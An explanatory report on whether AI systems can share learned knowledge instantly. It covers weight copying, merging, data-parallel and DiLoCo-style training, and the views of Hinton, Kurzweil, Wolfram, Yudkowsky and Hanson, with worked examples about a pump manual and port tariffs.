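# Could AI systems share what they learn instantly? Copying, merging and extracting knowledge in neural networks

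## What does it mean for one machine to pass on what it has learned?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as telling a cat from a dog or finishing a sentence, from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. The programmers set up a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes them until the program's answers are good enough. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and some current models have more than a trillion weights.

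A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which can be saved as a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the copy will answer questions as the original does. A surgeon cannot pass on twenty years of practice to a student this way. Many people therefore expect that once one AI system has learned something, all the others will have it almost at once. How far they are right depends on what has to be transferred and on what the receiving system has already learned.

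### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −1. The sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were 0.5, the unit would pass on 2.5. The numbers that the units pass on are the network's activations. They last only while the network processes an input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

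A network learns nothing lasting from ordinary use. When a user tells a chatbot her dog's name, the name enters the text of the conversation and the activations the network computes from it, but the network's weights do not change. The next conversation starts without the name unless the surrounding software has saved it and adds it to the new text.

Training is what changes the weights. A language model in training receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly speaking the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training procedure measures how wrong the prediction was. It then works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the error. This quantity is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step against it:

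new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

The procedure then repeats with the next stretch of text. After enough steps, the model predicts well and has learned grammar, capital cities and much else. Nobody decides which weight will hold which fact. Training on one sentence changes many weights slightly, so each weight ends up reflecting many sentences. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

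Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to an already trained model, using new and usually much less text. The update is the change this makes to the weights, calculated by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it.

A checkpoint is a saved file of all the weights at one moment, and each running instance started from it is a copy. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, includes an outline of such a file for a small image classifier with about 62,000 weights. The file has ten entries, including one labeled "fc1.weight" that holds a table of 120 by 400 numbers, and the others look much the same. The labels all refer to layers of the network rather than to subjects it has learned about, and the same is true of a file a million times the size.

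### Why there is no record to send

A port might keep its charges in a conventional database, with one row for each kind of cargo. If a neighbouring port wants the row for frozen fish, a clerk can export it and the neighbour can add it to its own table. The whole row is copied, without any others, and the neighbour's existing rows do not change.

Nobody can do the same with a network, because it has no rows. European regulators faced this problem when they had to decide whether a model still contains personal data after training on them. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, observed in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that AI models usually lack "records that may be directly isolated or linked". They contain parameters, or weights, that represent probabilistic relationships in the training data. But the Board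 wrote that information can remain "absorbed" in the weights and that someone may be able to extract it, so regulators have to judge each model case by case.

It is also doubtful that a language model stores each fact in a single place. In a well-designed database, every query about the capital of France draws on the same entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models work that way. They asked a model about 230 simple facts in six formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false, at 105 checkpoints from its training. If the model stored each fact in one shared place, then once it could retrieve a fact in one format, it should also be able to retrieve it in any other format that it had mastered in general. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, it could not do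 so by the expected checkpoint. A larger model did no better, failing in 50.3% of cases, although its figure fell to 33.5% under a stricter standard for what counts as retrieving a fact.

The same researchers then searched four other models for small groups of internal components on which one fact in one format depended, and found them. In one representative set of results, switching off such a group cut performance on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, and changed performance on other facts and other formats by at most 8%. So knowledge is not spread evenly across the whole network. But someone who copied the components behind "What is the capital of France?" might well miss those the model uses for the multiple-choice version.

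*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, warns that removing or changing one piece of information in a model can affect unrelated knowledge, because the model's facts share weights with other things it has learned.

### Two copies, a pump and a port

For example, a company might start two copies of a language model with one trillion weights from the same checkpoint. Its engineers fine-tune copy A on the repair manual of an industrial pump and copy B on the tariff schedule of a port. Copy A can now identify which seal fits the pump, and copy B can give the port's charge for landing a crate of machine parts. The company would like each copy to have both kinds of knowledge, because some questions require both, such as which parts a worn bearing calls for and what it will cost to bring them in through the port.

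The engineers could of course train each copy on the other's document, so any transfer has to compete with that. Learning a manual turns out to be more laborious than it sounds. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, point out that niche documents such as manuals seldom repeat a fact, and that plain further training on them therefore has trouble fixing the facts in the weights. The usual remedy is to have a strong language model write many paraphrases, which costs a lot of computing. (Their own, cheaper remedy is to replace some of the input words at random during training, so that the model rarely sees exactly the same passage twice.)

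In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply as the model overfitted, meaning it learned the exact wording at the expense of everything else. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with seven billion weights or more. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) used 24 varied examples for each of 247 facts, or 5,928 examples in total. At that rate, a manual with 10,000 facts would need 240,000.

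### Copying the whole file

Compared with this, copying is almost free. If each of the trillion weights takes up 16 bits, the size of the file and the time to send it over a link of 100 gigabits a second are

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 terabytes

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

That figure is for one link, but data centres have many, and engineers have a strong reason to use them all. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and error, one group of machines adjusts the weights while another runs copies that attempt the tasks. The copies repeatedly need updated weights, and expensive hardware may sit idle while they wait. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, report a transfer of Kimi K2, an open model of about a trillion weights whose 16-bit file is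 the same 2 terabytes. They sent it from 32 training machines to 16 machines that together held four running copies. Each machine had eight graphics processors (GPUs). The transfer totalled 7.9 terabytes and took 7.53 seconds. They estimate that it would take about 1.25 seconds if the network hardware were the only limit.

Other engineers get similar figures. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that an 8-bit version of the same model, half the size, takes several minutes to transfer through disk, 53 seconds when a few machines broadcast it to all the others, and 7.2 seconds when every training machine sends its own share directly. Having many receivers is not much of an obstacle either. According to *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), a software package for this job, updating Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds.

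Larger models take longer to send, but not by enough to matter here. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a successor, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, which would take about seven and a half minutes to send over the single link. The file can be much smaller, since NVIDIA lists the model's weights in a format that uses about 4 bits for each.

The copy is also exact, with two provisos. The receiving network must have the same layout, since the file is only a set of tables and each table has to fit the layer it is for. And the engineers must not round the numbers to fewer bits on the way, as they sometimes do to save memory. If both conditions hold, the receiver ends up with the same weights as the sender, down to the last bit. (An engineer who wants to continue the training, and not just run the model, needs some extra records of how it was going. Inkawhich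 notes that these often make the file two to three times larger.)

So the company could send A's file to B and have the pump manual in place within minutes, or within seconds on good hardware. But loading a checkpoint overwrites the numbers already in memory, and what B had learned about the port existed only in its particular values of those trillion numbers. B would become a second copy of A, able to repair the pump but without what it had learned about the tariffs.

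Let θ be the weights of the checkpoint from which both copies started, and let a and b be the updates from the manual and the tariff schedule. Copy A has the weights θ + a, and copy B has θ + b. Loading A's file into copy B replaces θ + b with θ + a, so b is lost. An obvious alternative is to add both updates, giving θ + a + b. This sum takes only moments to compute, but the resulting network is not guaranteed to retain what both copies learned, or even to work properly.

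Loading only part of A's file does not solve this problem. PyTorch allows it, and Inkawhich recommends it as a starting point for training a new model. But the engineer has to choose the parts by layer. She can load only A's fortieth layer, for example, but she cannot select only what A learned about the pump.

### Four tests of a clean transfer

The company wants to do roughly what the clerk did with the row for frozen fish. We can call a transfer clean if it is complete, selective, additive and efficient.

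A transfer is complete if B can use everything that A learned from the manual. A model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, for instance by finishing the sentence in which the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact if it can answer questions about it across different phrasings and in both directions. If B can complete the manual's sentence about how tightly to fasten the casing bolts, but cannot tell a mechanic which bolts take that setting, it has encoded the fact without knowing it, and the transfer is incomplete. A test in a single question format could easily miss this, since facts often failed to carry over between formats in the experiments of Elhelo and colleagues.

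A transfer is selective if B gets A's knowledge of pumps without any other changes that training made to A. For example, A may now answer every question in the clipped style of a manual, or be able to recite the service staff's private telephone numbers from the appendix.

The transfer is additive if B keeps both its knowledge of the tariffs and its general abilities. Keeping what a model already has can be harder than adding something new, even in ordinary training. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) notes that large models easily memorise a small set of documents, and lists retaining earlier abilities as one of the challenges of updating a model.

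Finally, a transfer is efficient if it takes far fewer resources than training B on the manual from the start. Without this test, passing the others would prove little, because the company can always train B on the manual too.

Copying the whole file does as well as possible on completeness, because B ends up with everything A has, in the same form. It also takes very little computation. It fails on selectivity, because the file contains A's habits and telephone numbers as well as its knowledge of the pump. It fails badly on additivity, because A's file overwrites what B knew about the tariffs. The engineers could then train B on the tariffs again, but this would repeat work already done and might damage the knowledge of the pump.

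These failures do no harm when B has learned nothing since the common checkpoint and the company is happy with everything that A's training changed, because there is then nothing to lose or filter out. In that case, copying A's weights shares what it has learned almost instantly. Companies normally put a new model into service this way, training it once and starting as many copies as they need. The same thing happens in the transfers that Hao and colleagues describe, where the running copies do no learning and take whatever weights the training machines send.

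Sharing becomes difficult when two copies have each learned something, as A and B have. The engineers then have five other methods to try. They can pool the learning by repeatedly combining the two copies' updates during training. They can let each copy finish training and then merge the two sets of weights. They can look for the part of A that holds the pump manual and copy only that part to B. They can have A write answers about the pump and train B on them, which is called distillation. Or they can leave B's weights unchanged and give it either an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights for that subject, or the text of the manual.

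## Who says machines will share knowledge instantly, and who doubts it?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology forecaster, made the claim in *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001. He said that human brains have no "quick downloading ports". He could not download his knowledge of French to a listener, "but machines can". He thought a human-level machine might get through twenty years of schooling in a few weeks or days, and could then share what it had learned with other machines.

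In this version, machines can share knowledge directly because they have a port, which people lack. Neural networks do have something like a port, since an engineer can read and overwrite every weight. But loading the French speaker's whole file would erase any Japanese the receiving machine had learned. Kurzweil sets no conditions on the receiving machine, such as having the same design or training as the sender, so his claim covers machines in general.

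The philosopher Nick Bostrom included memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he also expected digital minds to have better memory and components ten million times faster than neurons. These advantages don't depend on sharing, so a machine might learn faster than a person even if it had to learn everything for itself.

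### Hinton's argument from identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the claim today and has argued for it since 2022. His version is more specific than Kurzweil's because he names a mechanism.

Hinton begins by saying that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made chips, but can run the same network on physically different machines. He calls such a network immortal because what it has learned can survive the loss of any one machine.

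In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes an alternative that imitates biology. Engineers could build computers from very low-power analog circuits, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. These circuits would all differ slightly, and each computer would learn to use the quirks of its own circuits. Its weights would therefore be of little use to any other computer, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and he thinks brains work this way too.

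A mortal computer can still pass on what it knows if a younger one learns to mimic its outputs, as a student learns from a teacher, but Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process". Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can instead each train on a different dataset and then average the changes to their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

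For the company's two copies, with the pump manual and the port tariffs, averaging would mean giving both of them the weights

θ + (a + b) / 2

where θ is the common checkpoint and a and b are the two updates. In the exchange Hinton has in mind, each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb the data it has just seen, and then all the copies make the average change. They are therefore still identical afterwards and can do it again with the next batch of data.

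He has kept to this argument. In June 2026, Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reported on an interview in which he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that today's models are already conscious, a much more contested opinion. In the same interview, he said he had always assumed that making digital machines more like brains would make them smarter. An excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him as saying he changed his mind when he realised that they had something "much better than our brains", by which he meant the ability of copies to share knowledge.

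In the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their updates. He usually estimates that people convey about 100 bits per sentence. At that rate, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years for someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds without stopping.

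Accounts of his talks give different numbers. *Hinton*, a set of unofficial lecture notes, gives trillions of bits per exchange, while Stellar Moments, a site that summarises talks, gives a billion, which is ten million times as much as speech. The difference from speech is vast in either case, but it is a difference in the amount of data sent, which may not measure knowledge.

According to Stellar Moments' summary of a talk for a general audience at Queen's University, Hinton asked his listeners to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and share their weights as they go. After a few years, every student would know the content of all thousand courses.

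This is possible only if the students in the analogy are copies of one another. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* refers to "identical digital agents", and *Frontiers of AI*, an attendee's notes on a lecture Hinton gave in Toronto in 2025, also describes him speaking of agents with the same model. Two digital networks with different designs cannot average their weights, because their tables do not match. One can learn by mimicking the other's outputs, but that is the slower method Hinton assigns to mortal computers, so being digital is not enough for two machines to share knowledge quickly.

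### What "instantly" leaves out

Hinton sometimes puts the claim more strongly. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") quotes him as saying that digital intelligences "can share what they know instantly". He compares them to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. The article, by a physicist, argues that this misleads the public.

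Its main objection is that chatbots in public use do not learn from their conversations. This is true of ordinary chatbots, whose weights stay fixed in use, so a chatbot in Seoul cannot learn something at noon and pass it to a copy in Toronto a minute later. The objection is weaker against Hinton's explanation of how chatbots came to know so much, because that explanation concerns copies working together during training.

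The physicist also objects to Hinton's insistence that copies do *exactly* the same thing. Large parallel computations can indeed give slightly different results on different hardware, partly because machines handle rounding differently. This matters little here, because engineers can still send the weights without error, and tiny differences in what each copy computes do not prevent averaging.

A more serious objection is that training on one server may lower a weight while training on another raises it. The physicist doubts that anyone can reconcile the two changes. Averaging them makes them partly cancel, but the result isn't guaranteed to keep what either copy learned.

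Averaging also doesn't fit the comparison with 10,000 people well. Suppose only one copy in 10,000 has come across a certain fact, and the others have no reason to change the same weights. Averaging then reduces that copy's change to a ten-thousandth of its size. The copies do what "everybody makes the average change" describes, which is a weaker claim than "everybody else automatically knew it".

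### Wolfram's guess

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, raised a different doubt in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), two decades before Hinton's argument. He was asking whether a system that thinks like a human needs language at all. He allowed that individuals whose underlying details were sufficiently identical might communicate by "directly transferring low-level patterns of activity" (p. 630). But he guessed that this would no longer work once their experiences differed, and concluded that they would then need "some form of general intermediate representation or language" (p. 631).

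He offers this as a guess, without arguing for it, but how neural networks work suggests a reason. Patterns of activity correspond to activations, and what an activation represents depends on the weights around it. Suppose a unit in copy A has come to respond to worn bearings, while the unit in the same position in copy B has come to respond to refrigerated cargo. If an engineer feeds A's activation into B, B's later layers will process it as a sign of refrigerated cargo.

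How soon this happens is less clear. Two copies trained separately for a few small steps from the same checkpoint are still nearly the same network, and their units probably still respond to nearly the same things. So Wolfram's guess that transfer fails "as soon as" experiences differ may be too strong, even if he is right about individuals with long separate histories.

Language models already have an intermediate representation of the kind he describes, because they can read and write text. Copy A can write out what it knows about the pump, and a model of any design can read it. This is much slower than sending activations or weights, and it is again limited to about 100 bits per sentence.

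### Yudkowsky and Hanson on trading what AIs know

The fullest argument over sharing took place on blogs in 2008, between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. The larger question was whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it became far more capable than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected many AIs and their owners to advance together. The answer depended heavily on whether AIs could trade what they had learned, because improvements that spread easily give no single system much of a lead.

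Yudkowsky thought such trade would be difficult. He notes (p. 278) that a programmer at the time could buy raw data, such as a database of chess games, but nobody sold what he called cognitive content, meaning knowledge that one AI had already processed and another could plug in.

He then gives a reason that would hold even for two AIs running the same program. Suppose each sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it, and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language". They could match up their concepts by looking at one apple together, and build a common vocabulary by repeating this for many other concepts, but someone would have to do this work. He expected the problem to be much worse between AIs with different designs. It would take an immense amount of work, he writes, just to set up a language in which they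 could tell each other what they took to be facts (p. 279).

He also expected that, for most applications, it would be easier to start with standard examples and redo the learning. On page 280 he added that cheaper computing strengthens this argument, because it makes relearning from shared data cheaper too. He suspected that growing sophistication would make sharing harder for a long time before it made it easier.

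Yudkowsky did allow exceptions. AIs built on the same architecture by the same programmers might be able to pass on learned content "with a fair amount of work", and he could imagine a family of similar agents designed for the purpose. He also doubted that translation problems would stop a superintelligence in the long run. Hinton's identical copies, which average their updates as they learn, are close to the family of agents Yudkowsky imagined. The two men could both be right, because the AIs in the apple example form their concepts separately, while Hinton's copies form theirs together.

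In a post that begins on page 339, Hanson replied that almost every new technology first appears in a "dizzying variety" of styles and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail were among the styles that did not last. He said the AI designs of 2008 were incompatible because researchers with grand visions always go their own way, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share code.

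He also thought that sharing would help, because an AI needs a great deal of content as well as a good architecture. On page 341 he writes that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups whose shared standards let them accumulate improvements. In a comment on page 342 he explains that by content he meant anything within the architecture that helps it focus its attention well, not mainly facts such as the capital of France.

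The two arguments address somewhat different questions. Hanson gave reasons why designs would converge and why people would want to share. If he was right, engineers would at least have tables of matching shape to work with. But Yudkowsky's apple example already assumes that the AIs have the same program. The difficulty is that each AI has learned separately, so a common design standard would not by itself give two networks a common code for apples.

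### Fifteen years later

Readers who revisited the debate's predictions in 2023 disagreed about who had won this point. Those who favored Hanson pointed out that AI developers had converged, as he predicted, on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Developers routinely took a network trained for one purpose and reused what it had learned for others. They adapted language models to handle images without enormous difficulty. They could also take two image generators fine-tuned from a common ancestor, average their weights and get a sensible mixture of the two. People did this sharing, not the AIs themselves, but on this view it still showed clearly that thoughts were not "written in a different language".

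Others would have sided with Yudkowsky. One of them thought it was almost impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge unless one trained on the other's outputs. Developers who changed a model's architecture generally discarded the old version and trained the new one from scratch, as Yudkowsky's argument about cost would predict. The same critic suspected that averaging weights worked only for image generators.

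That suspicion was wrong. A defender of Hanson's side pointed to experiments in which averaging had also worked for language models that shared their starting weights and early training. But the critic replied that the vast majority of pairs of language models don't meet this condition, and the defender agreed.

Most of the evidence for Hanson fits this pattern. A developer who reuses a trained network for a new purpose copies all of it and trains it further. The averaged image generators derive from the same earlier network. The examples that connect an image network to a language model are stronger evidence, because the two networks learned separately. In some of those experiments, the researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only a simple linear mapping to turn the image network's activations into input for the language model. Wolfram's intermediate representation may therefore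 be quite simple in some cases. But such a connection only lets the language model use the image network's activations for the current image, and doesn't add what the image network has learned to the language model's own weights.

One reader who doubted that sharing was easy proposed a test in which one transformer is trained on text that mentions fact X but never fact Y, and a second on text that mentions Y but never X. Someone would then try to share the facts easily, so that each model knows both. The reader expected this to fail.

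Another reader answered with a larger example, in which someone joins a model that knows only English to one that knows only Japanese and trains some additional parts to make a translator. The reader thought it more likely than not that training those parts would take less than 1% of the computing used to train the two models, but knew of nobody who had tried it. The doubter replied with Yudkowsky's argument about how much computing is needed, saying that one could probably train a better translator from scratch with less than 1% of the computing.

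Another suggestion was that people had little reason to try. Language models are trained on very similar text and so learn mostly the same things, which means joining two of them would add little. If so, the lack of examples in 2023 was only weak evidence that sharing is hard.

The X-and-Y test addresses the central disagreement, but it needs a more precise definition before anyone can pass or fail it. "Easily share" has to exclude text and retraining, because the challenge is trivial if the first model can write X down and the second can read it or train on it. The models' history also matters, because two fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint have a much better chance than two models trained separately from different random weights. Experiments on merging models mostly concern such fine-tuned copies. A strict version would also ask a question that requires both facts, such as the company's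 question about what it will cost to bring replacement parts for a worn bearing through the port.

### Which claims are about identical copies

Hinton's claim about averaging concerns identical copies. Researchers can test it by training copies of one model on different data, combining their updates and comparing the result with a single model trained on all the data. Success would not show that machines in general can share knowledge this way, and it would not count against Hinton if two unrelated models failed to exchange anything.

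Kurzweil's claim and the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson are about machines in general. To count as evidence in this report, a result must come from neural networks that learned separately, preferably with different designs. One network must gain specific knowledge from the other, such as French, without losing what it already knew, and with much less computation than learning it from scratch would take.

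The company's two copies started out identical, as Hinton requires, but if each finishes its training alone, they also become individuals with different experiences, as Wolfram had in mind.

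## How do identical copies pool what they learn during training?

The company's copies became different networks because each finished its training alone. In Hinton's argument, copies combine their changes while they are still learning. Engineers already train large language models this way, using a standard method called data-parallel training, because one machine would take far too long to get through all the text.

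### One step of data-parallel training

Suppose the company goes back to the checkpoint θ and wants both copies to learn both documents. At each step, copy A reads a few passages of the pump manual, and copy B reads equally many passages of the tariff schedule. Each copy computes the gradient for its own passages, g_A or g_B, but does not change its weights yet. The copies first exchange their gradients and average them. Then both take the same step:

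new θ = θ − η × (g_A + g_B) / 2

Here η is the step size. With N copies, the rule becomes

new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

A single learner that read all the passages at once would take exactly this step. Its error would be the average over all the passages, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For example, if A's gradient for one weight is 0.6 and B's is −0.2, the average is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, both copies lower the weight by 0.02. The single learner's gradient averages 0.6 over half of its passages and −0.2 over the other half, so it also lowers the weight by 0.02.

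After the step, A and B still have the same weights and can do it again with the next passages. They remain identical to each other and to the single learner for as long as training lasts, apart from tiny rounding differences. (Engineers mostly use more elaborate rules, such as AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to its earlier gradients. The result is still the same, because every copy applies the rule to the same average.)

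Hinton's claim holds exactly in this case. This also weakens the objection that one copy may raise a weight while another lowers it, since a single learner reading both documents would combine the same opposing changes in the same way. If only one copy in 10,000 encounters a fact, averaging shrinks that copy's change to a ten-thousandth, but a fact that appeared in one of 10,000 passages would affect a single learner just as little. Each copy learns what one learner would have learned from all the data in batches of that size, and that may include little about any particular fact.

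Pooling at every step creates heavy network traffic, because each copy has to send a number for every weight. Each copy then has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a technical report from Google, points out that a single failing machine can hold up the entire training run.

### What happens when copies exchange less often

Engineers can reduce communication between copies by letting each copy take several training steps alone before the next exchange. The copies are then no longer equivalent to one learner, because from the second step on, each copy computes its gradient at weights that the others don't have.

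A network with a single weight w is enough to show the problem. Suppose copy A's error is ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10, and copy B's error is 2w², which is lowest at w = 0. If the copies average their gradients at every step, they settle at w = 2, where their average error is 20. If each trains alone until it stops improving, A ends at 10 and B at 0. Averaging those weights gives w = 5, where the average error is 31.25. The result is worse because a simple average doesn't account for B's error rising faster than A's as the weight moves away from each copy's best value. Researchers use the term "drift" for copies growing apart in this way, and it tends to get worse the longer the copies train alone and the more their data differ.

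McMahan and colleagues published the classic version of this approach, federated averaging, in 2017. Each copy trains on its own data for a while, then all of them average their weights and continue from the average. Douillard, Feng and colleagues adapted it to language models in *DiLoCo* (2023). They let each copy train alone for 500 steps, then averaged the total changes to their weights. They passed this average to a second training rule with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Plain averaging performed poorly in their tests.

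Their main experiment used a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, they continued training in several ways and measured perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| How training continued | Time | Text processed | Perplexity |
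|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, gradients averaged at every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, exchange every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One learner, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The eight copies did slightly better here when they exchanged 500 times less often than at every step. But a single learner that worked through the same amount of text in eight times as many steps did better still. It could build each step on the previous one, while the eight copies took their steps in parallel.

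Douillard and colleagues also tested for drift by sorting the training text into clusters of similar passages and giving each copy a different cluster. The copies learned more slowly at first than copies with randomly mixed text, but ended at a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.08 for the random mix. Longer gaps between exchanges made the results somewhat worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50. So drift stayed small over hundreds of steps, at least in a small model whose clusters all came from one collection of web pages.

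### From eight copies to training over the internet

DiLoCo is meant for machines without fast connections between them. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a later study of the method, each copy should ideally run on hardware in one place, so that only the occasional exchanges between copies cross the slow links.

The 2026 version from Google also lets the copies train without waiting for one another. It splits the network into 24 parts and exchanges one part at each step, so each weight is exchanged once every 24 steps. A model with nine billion weights trained this way by eight copies averaged 68.0 on a set of text tests and 55.3 on a set of image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary data-parallel training.

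The new method greatly reduces traffic. The team simulated a model with five billion weights training across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. Data-parallel training needed links of 198 gigabits a second to keep the processors busy 95% of the time. The new method needed 3.3 gigabits a second, or 0.84 if engineers rounded each number in the update to 4 bits. In a separate test on a smaller model, that rounding raised the error by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

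The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026), in the blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The technical report, however, calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had set aside the extra bandwidth that a serious conventional run would use.

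In the same report, the updates from different copies were almost at right angles to each other for most of the network, meaning that they had little in common but did not systematically cancel. Averaging M such updates of equal length gives a result shorter by a factor of √M, so the average of 16 copies' updates moves the weights only a quarter as far as each would alone. The team therefore averaged the directions and lengths of the updates separately. With 16 copies of a model with two billion weights, using this method for everything except the table that turns tokens into numbers raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

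The number of copies that contribute to each exchange also matters. On a mixture of faster and slower chips, the average score on image tests was 37.6 when the system waited for all eight copies, but 25.7 when it went ahead with whichever copy was ready. Waiting just long enough for most of the others to catch up brought the score back to 37.0.

The largest of these tests ran over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens on volunteers' computers. The project paid the volunteers for useful contributions. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), up to 20 copies took part at once. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each copy sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits. Each copy kept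 whatever it had not sent and added that to its next update, which may be why such coarse rounding did not ruin the training here.

This made each message more than 146 times smaller. Together with the 30 steps between exchanges, it cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending every gradient in full. Because anyone could join, a validator guarded against useless or dishonest updates by applying a sample of them and checking whether each one reduced the model's error.

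The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in their data and training methods. We therefore can't tell exactly how much the rare exchanges reduced quality, though the loss cannot have been crippling.

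### How much knowledge is in a trillion bits?

A copy with a trillion weights sends 16 trillion bits per exchange if it uses a 16-bit number for each weight, which is more than the trillion bits Hinton estimates. But the other copies learn far less than 16 trillion bits of information from that message.

The receiving copies already have the sender's weights, so they could compute the same gradient themselves from the same passages. The gradient therefore cannot give them more new information than the passages would. In the Covenant run, each copy read about 390,000 tokens per step. The model's vocabulary had about 262,000 tokens, so 18 bits were enough to identify each one, and all the text a copy read in one step would fit into about 7 million bits. A copy of a trillion-weight model that read the same text would send a message two million times as large as that text.

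Engineers have the copies exchange gradients instead of text because this saves computing. Sending the text would use less bandwidth, but each copy that received it would still have to process it. A gradient contains the result of processing that another copy has already done.

A network's storage capacity is another limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. They measured capacity with random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

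Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 in a test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits for each weight an adapter adds, and treats this as a lower bound.

Even at 3.6 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model can memorise only 3.6 trillion bits in its entire training. When the copies exchange one 16-bit number per weight, a single exchange contains 16 trillion bits, more than four times as many. If training takes 100,000 steps and fills the model completely, the copies retain an average of 36 million bits per step.

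Even 36 million bits is a lot compared with speech. At the speaking rate behind the earlier figure of 1,600 years for a trillion bits, a person would need three weeks of nonstop talking to convey that much. But counting a trillion bits per exchange, instead of what the model can keep, exaggerates the advantage by a factor of almost 28,000. Neither figure measures how useful the knowledge is. A rule of arithmetic may take up very few bits and improve many answers, and experiments with random data do not capture that.

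### When more copies stop helping

A thousand copies learn less than a thousand times as fast as one, and a developer cannot shorten training indefinitely by buying more machines. Each copy's gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text. Averaging the gradients makes the estimate less noisy, but with diminishing returns. Four copies halve the noise, and it takes 100 to reduce it to a tenth. While noise is the main problem, a better estimate lets engineers take larger training steps. Once the estimate is nearly right, further copies add little.

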